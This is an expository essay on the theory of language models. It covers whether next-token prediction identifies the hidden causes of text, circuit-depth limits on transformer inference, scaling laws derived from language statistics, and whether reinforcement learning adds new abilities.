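Even a restricted theory can leave several sets of hidden causes that fit the data equally well. Suppose each writer picks a coin and tosses it three times to produce a document. In one world, half of the writers use a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and half use one that lands heads 80% of the time. In another, half use a fair coin, a quarter use a coin that lands heads 7.6% of the time, and a quarter use one that lands heads 92.4% of the time. Every possible document has the same probability in both worlds (0.26 for three heads, for example), so neither more data of this kind nor a larger model would make it possible to tell them apart. With four tosses per document, the worlds would differ slightly, since four heads has a probability of 0.206 in the first and 0.214 in the second.

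A hidden variable is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, apart from harmless changes such as renaming its values. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a result of this kind for next-token prediction. In their model, θ is a combination of discrete concepts, such as the language of a text or the gender of the person described. The context x and the next token are linked only through θ. Let f(x) be the list of numbers from which a network computes its next-token probabilities. Under their assumptions,

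$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log q(\theta_i\mid x)\big]_i+b$$

The bracket lists the log-posterior of every possible combination of concepts, and A and b are fixed. If this is right, a network trained only to predict tokens learns something close to a linear summary of the Bayesian posterior.

The theorem requires the model to match the true next-token distribution exactly. It also requires token vectors that vary in enough directions, which is easy to satisfy. The context and the next token must together almost determine θ, which is Jiang's low-ambiguity condition. Replacing the next token with another from a chosen set must barely change the posterior, and each token in that set, taken alone, must give almost the same probabilities over concepts.

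That last assumption requires certain differences between tokens to be tiny, but the matrix A is built from those same differences. The assumption therefore shrinks the error term, but it can shrink the informative term too. Also, twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations, while f(x) has at most some thousands of entries, so a linear summary that short must discard most of the posterior.

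#### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues first tested the result on artificial data with known binary concepts. A linear classifier read the concepts from the trained network more accurately when there were more observed variables, which reduced ambiguity. For real models, they used 27 sets of word pairs that differ in one concept. They computed the direction in which each concept changes f(x), trained a classifier for each concept, and checked whether each classifier responded only to its own direction. The results were close to this pattern in Llama 2, Pythia and two other model families.

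A classifier trained on the same pairs would be expected to line up with the direction for its own concept, so the weak response to other concepts is more informative. The researchers also chose the concepts themselves. The test shows that 27 familiar distinctions can be read from these models, but many sets of underlying causes would allow that. Finding the concepts without labels was harder. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features without predefined concepts. The best-matching features had average correlations below 0.8 with the classifiers' estimates of the concepts.

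*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Yibo Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) explains the linear pattern partly by the training algorithm. In the paper's latent-variable model, the next-token objective and the built-in bias of gradient descent together lead language models to represent concepts as straight-line directions. If so, some of the order inside language models comes from how developers train them, and that order is weaker evidence about the causes behind the text.

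#### What the distribution fixes inside a model

Two models with identical output could work quite differently inside. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) worked out how much they can differ in the last step of the computation, where a model combines a context vector with a vector for each token. If two models give exactly the same next-token probabilities, the parts of one model's vectors that affect the output must be linear transformations of the corresponding parts of the other's, even if one model's vectors have more dimensions. Under further conditions, a linear pattern such as "easy" relating to "easiest" as "lucky" does to "luckiest" appears in all models with the same probabilities or in none.

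This result lets researchers study one model and draw conclusions about others, but only if the models' output distributions are exactly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that near-equality isn't enough. It constructs pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence, yet no linear map comes close to turning one model's context vectors into the other's. The construction rearranges clusters of contexts and has both models give almost all the probability to a single answer in every context. Good models of text often spread probability over several answers, so real language models needn't differ this much. Nielsen and colleagues did, however, find image classifiers that performed well but had dissimilar representations. In their artificial experiments, wider networks resembled one another more.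 That fits the idea that larger models converge on a common solution, though this solution needn't consist of the true causes.

In *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept that a distribution generally has many hidden descriptions and argue that a further principle is needed to choose among them. They propose preferring descriptions that reduce uncertainty as fast as possible, which resembles choosing the shortest code. Such a principle could select a useful set of hidden causes, but these would match what writers meant only if people's intentions happen to be the most economical description of their text.

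The strongest defence of the theory is that a model can predict text without identifying its true causes. The model can use one internal state for any two contexts that give the same probabilities for everything that follows, and the text itself determines which contexts these are. Shai and colleagues' small transformers stored information of roughly this kind. But after "The chicken is ready to eat", the state is the same whether the writer meant that the chicken was food or a hungry bird. It records the odds between the two intentions. Jiang's bound concerns only a model's output, so the identification problem doesn't affect it, but good output doesn't show that a model has discovered its writers' intentions.

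### Sizes, thresholds and the cost of inference

Jiang describes the results as an asymptotic analysis and gives no figure for the model size or amount of data needed. Low ambiguity also doesn't ensure that a given network can interpret a message, even if an ideal reader could infer its intention almost perfectly.

#### A nearly certain cause that is hard to find

Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2019), in *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?*, proved that a hidden label can be hard to compute even when the visible data almost determine it. Their example is a tree whose root has a hidden label. Each node passes a label to its children with some randomness, down to the leaves, which are all the reader sees. In one version with 16 labels, an ideal reader can name the root's label correctly with probability at least 0.999, yet doing any better than guessing is at least as hard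 as every problem in the complexity class NC¹.

A transformer may be unable to infer a text's hidden cause even when the text makes that cause almost certain. The class NC¹ contains problems that circuits can solve if their depth, the number of operations that must follow one another, grows with the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰, which is contained in NC¹, allows only a fixed depth, however long the input. The hard cases in NC¹ resemble following five cups through a shuffle, where every move and the order of the moves matter. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that transformers with limited numerical precision fall within TC⁰ when they answer in a single pass. Unless the two classes are the same, a fixed-depth transformer of this type must therefore fail on long enough texts that pose such problems.

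Inference on trees is not always this hard. Moitra and colleagues also studied trees with two labels, in which each child copies its parent with probability θ and otherwise takes a random label. Here θ is a number, not a hidden cause. With k children per node, a fixed-depth circuit can come arbitrarily close to the ideal reader if kθ² is large enough. The circuit takes a majority vote among the leaves of each small branch and then combines the votes. Computing the exact posterior for every possible set of leaves can still be as hard as any problem in NC¹, but typical sets are much easier.

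Agarwal and colleagues' small transformer, trained on hidden Markov sequences of 20 tokens, stayed close to the exact posterior on sequences of 50 tokens. This is encouraging, but 50 tokens are too few to test for a limit that concerns very long inputs.

The known limits that don't rest on an unproved conjecture are remote from practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a theorem by Chen and colleagues about applying L functions in succession. A transformer with L layers can't do this if

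$$H\,d\,p\;\le\;n^{\,2^{-4L}}$$

where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of each, p the numerical precision in bits and n the length of the prompt. With 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 65,536. Even for a single layer, the prompt would have to be about 10⁷⁷ tokens long before the theorem applied. The result matters as mathematics, but it can't explain why some particular model fails at a task.

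#### Written steps as part of the inference

A model can work around its fixed depth by writing intermediate results and reading them back. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) derives limits on what a transformer can do without the content of its chain of thought, regardless of how it was trained. In its experiments, the performance of models without the chain fell to the limit for shallow circuits once the input became too large for their depth. The same happened to open-weight reasoning models on a problem posed in words, and a chain of bounded length helped them less as the input grew.

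Gaitonde and colleagues found that memory provides a different benefit. Their artificial languages also grow from hidden trees. In one of them the tokens are colours, and every node must differ from its parent. A model that sees only a small window of recent tokens produces sequences that can look valid in each short stretch but that no valid tree could have generated. To imitate a text of n tokens faithfully, such a model needs a window proportional to n. If it can keep notes, a working memory that grows with the logarithm of n is enough. Transformers trained on texts of 4,096 and 6,561 tokens behaved much as the theory predicted, with and without notes.

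Hidden-intention theories can explain these results by treating written steps as part of the inference, but they then need to specify how many steps a task requires and how reliable each step must be. Jiang's account, in which an exact model has no computational limits, includes neither number.

#### Can the structure of text predict a scaling law?

A theory of finite models would need several results that are now missing. It would have to derive how the error in matching text falls with parameters, data and training steps. It would also have to specify how that error is distributed across tasks and how much error is compatible with success on each one.

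One of these links now exists for data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that distant words are only weakly related. Suppose the strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^{−κ}. In a sample of D training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^{−1/2}. A correlation stands out from the noise only if it is larger, which gives the longest useful distance:

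$$n^{*}\;\propto\;D^{\,1/(2\kappa)}$$

Suppose also that the uncertainty about the next token that a longer context could still remove falls as n^{−γ}. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its useful distance, the remaining loss comes from what lies beyond. Substituting n* gives

$$\text{excess loss}\;\propto\;D^{-\gamma/(2\kappa)}$$

For TinyStories, the researchers measured γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185, so doubling the data should cut the excess loss by about 12%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, or a cut of about 9%. The researchers made both predictions without fitting the scaling curve, and both agreed with the curves of the transformers they trained, within the margins of error. The theory also implies that learning to use words twice as far away takes about 3.4 times as much data in TinyStories. When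 the researchers rescaled the loss curves for different context lengths accordingly, the curves fell onto a single curve.

This comes closer to predicting a threshold than anything in Jiang's theory, since it ties the use of longer contexts to an amount of data. But it covers only cases in which data are the bottleneck, and only useful distances of a few tens of tokens. The value of γ also comes from the losses of trained models, because nobody can count long contexts directly. Different architectures did give similar values.

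The derivation doesn't use hidden causes. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a hidden hierarchy in language produces the two power laws, but they measure the laws and don't derive them from it. The connection is tighter for artificial languages. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) studies the random hierarchy model, in which fixed rules expand hidden symbols, level by level, into the visible text. As *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes, no string in this model could have come from two different rules, so it is unambiguous in much the way Jiang requires. Learning one correlation after another lowers the loss along a power law. Researchers can therefore derive a scaling law from hidden structure in an artificial language, but for natural text they have derived an exponent only from measured statistics,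 not yet from hidden structure.

Other work derives scaling laws without referring to the causes of text. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, split a model's error into parts due to training steps, architecture and data, and bound each part. Their exponents depend partly on how strongly each block of the network can amplify differences in its input. They define emergent intelligence by the existence of a limit as size, data and training grow without end. They share Jiang's difficulty, because a limit at infinity doesn't determine the size at which an ability appears.

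### Abilities that go beyond the training text

A perfect model of human text would reproduce human limitations. Given an unsolved problem and the word "Proof", it would continue as people do, usually with a mistaken attempt or an admission that they can't solve it. Getting closer to q can improve a model's mathematics only to the level of the text. But models have solved long-standing open problems, so something has moved them away from q. Reinforcement learning is designed to do this.

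#### What a reward changes

A common form of reinforcement learning gives each reply y a reward r and charges the model for straying from its pretrained distribution p. If training finds the best compromise, the new distribution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where λ sets how heavily straying is charged and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Jiang's account of later training is a special case in which the language is unambiguous and the reward depends only on the intention behind the reply. The extra factor then multiplies the probability of moving to each intention but does not change how that intention is worded, as Jiang recommends. If 20% of replies have an offensive intention and their reward is lower by 1, then with λ = 0.25 their share drops to about 0.5%.

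Rewards for correct answers don't fit this pattern. Someone who answers "348 + 275 =" with 613 has the same intention as someone who gives the correct answer, 623, so a reward that favors 623 has to change how well the model carries out that intention. The same applies to a reward that favors a valid proof over a subtly broken one. The difference between inferring a task and being able to do it was also a problem for the theory's explanation of arithmetic in small models.

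#### Drawing out or adding?

The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't create a reply that had a probability of zero. It is therefore technically right to say that reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining put in, but this explains little, because a language model gives every string some positive probability, including proofs of theorems that nobody has proved. For example, if a correct proof has a probability of one in a million, a reward of 1 with λ = 0.05 raises it to 99.8%.

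In practice, training can reward a success only after the model produces one. Ten thousand attempts at a one-in-a-million proof would have only about a 1% chance of producing a success. Progress is much easier if the problem can be broken into steps. Suppose the proof takes ten moves and the model gets each right a quarter of the time, which again gives odds of about one in a million. If practice on easier problems raises each move to 90%, the chance of completing the whole proof rises to 35%, even though the model has never seen or completed this proof before. The model could already make each move some of the time, but its ability to string all ten together is, for practical purposes, new.

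Some evidence suggests that such training mostly sharpens existing abilities. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, outscored GPT-4o with almost no improvement in pretraining loss. Yang and colleagues report that when models are trained to think at length, the variety of their output often shrinks early and their performance stops improving. Training would have this effect if it concentrated probability on solutions the model could already reach. Much of the reasoning models' advantage in *Ceiling of a Task* also came from the steps they wrote, since they returned to the baseline without them.

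There is also evidence that training can add abilities, if "adding" means making learnable what was previously out of reach. Gaitonde and colleagues cite work on parity problems, where the answer depends on whether certain bits have an odd sum. With noisy data, these problems are thought to be infeasible to learn from questions and answers alone, but they become learnable when the training data includes short written steps. The researchers supplied those steps, however, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning has to find useful steps itself. None of this evidence isolates the contribution of reinforcement learning to a mathematical discovery.

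#### Is a new proof a combination of known concepts?

Xie and colleagues' theory is the hardest to reconcile with a model producing new theorems, because their models failed on concepts missing from training. Jiang's theory leaves a little more room for new theorems, since a model may follow a familiar chain of intentions through unfamiliar subject matter. Hahn and Goyal's theory leaves the most room, because their models can build new tasks from known operations, and GPT-4's success on Skill-Mix suggests that large models can do something similar with language skills.

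A defender can go further and argue that every new theorem recombines known steps, since every formal proof applies a short list of logical rules found in textbooks. But by that standard every novel is a recombination of known letters. The theory is empty if its hidden variable can be anything. To have content, it needs to define which pieces count as known and measure how hard it is to find a new arrangement of them. Hahn and Goyal's description length is a start, since longer combinations have lower prior probability. But with 100 possible moves at each of ten steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and a prompt that states an unsolved problem contains no examples to narrow them down.

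In ordinary in-context learning, the examples overcome a low prior. In mathematics, a model overcomes it through search and checking. It tries an approach, the model or a proof checker rejects it, and the model tries another. Bayes' rule can describe how each failure should change the odds for the next attempt. But the prompt asks for a proof, so the writer's intention is clear from the start. Inferring that intention is easy, and the hidden-intention theory doesn't explain how the model then finds a proof.
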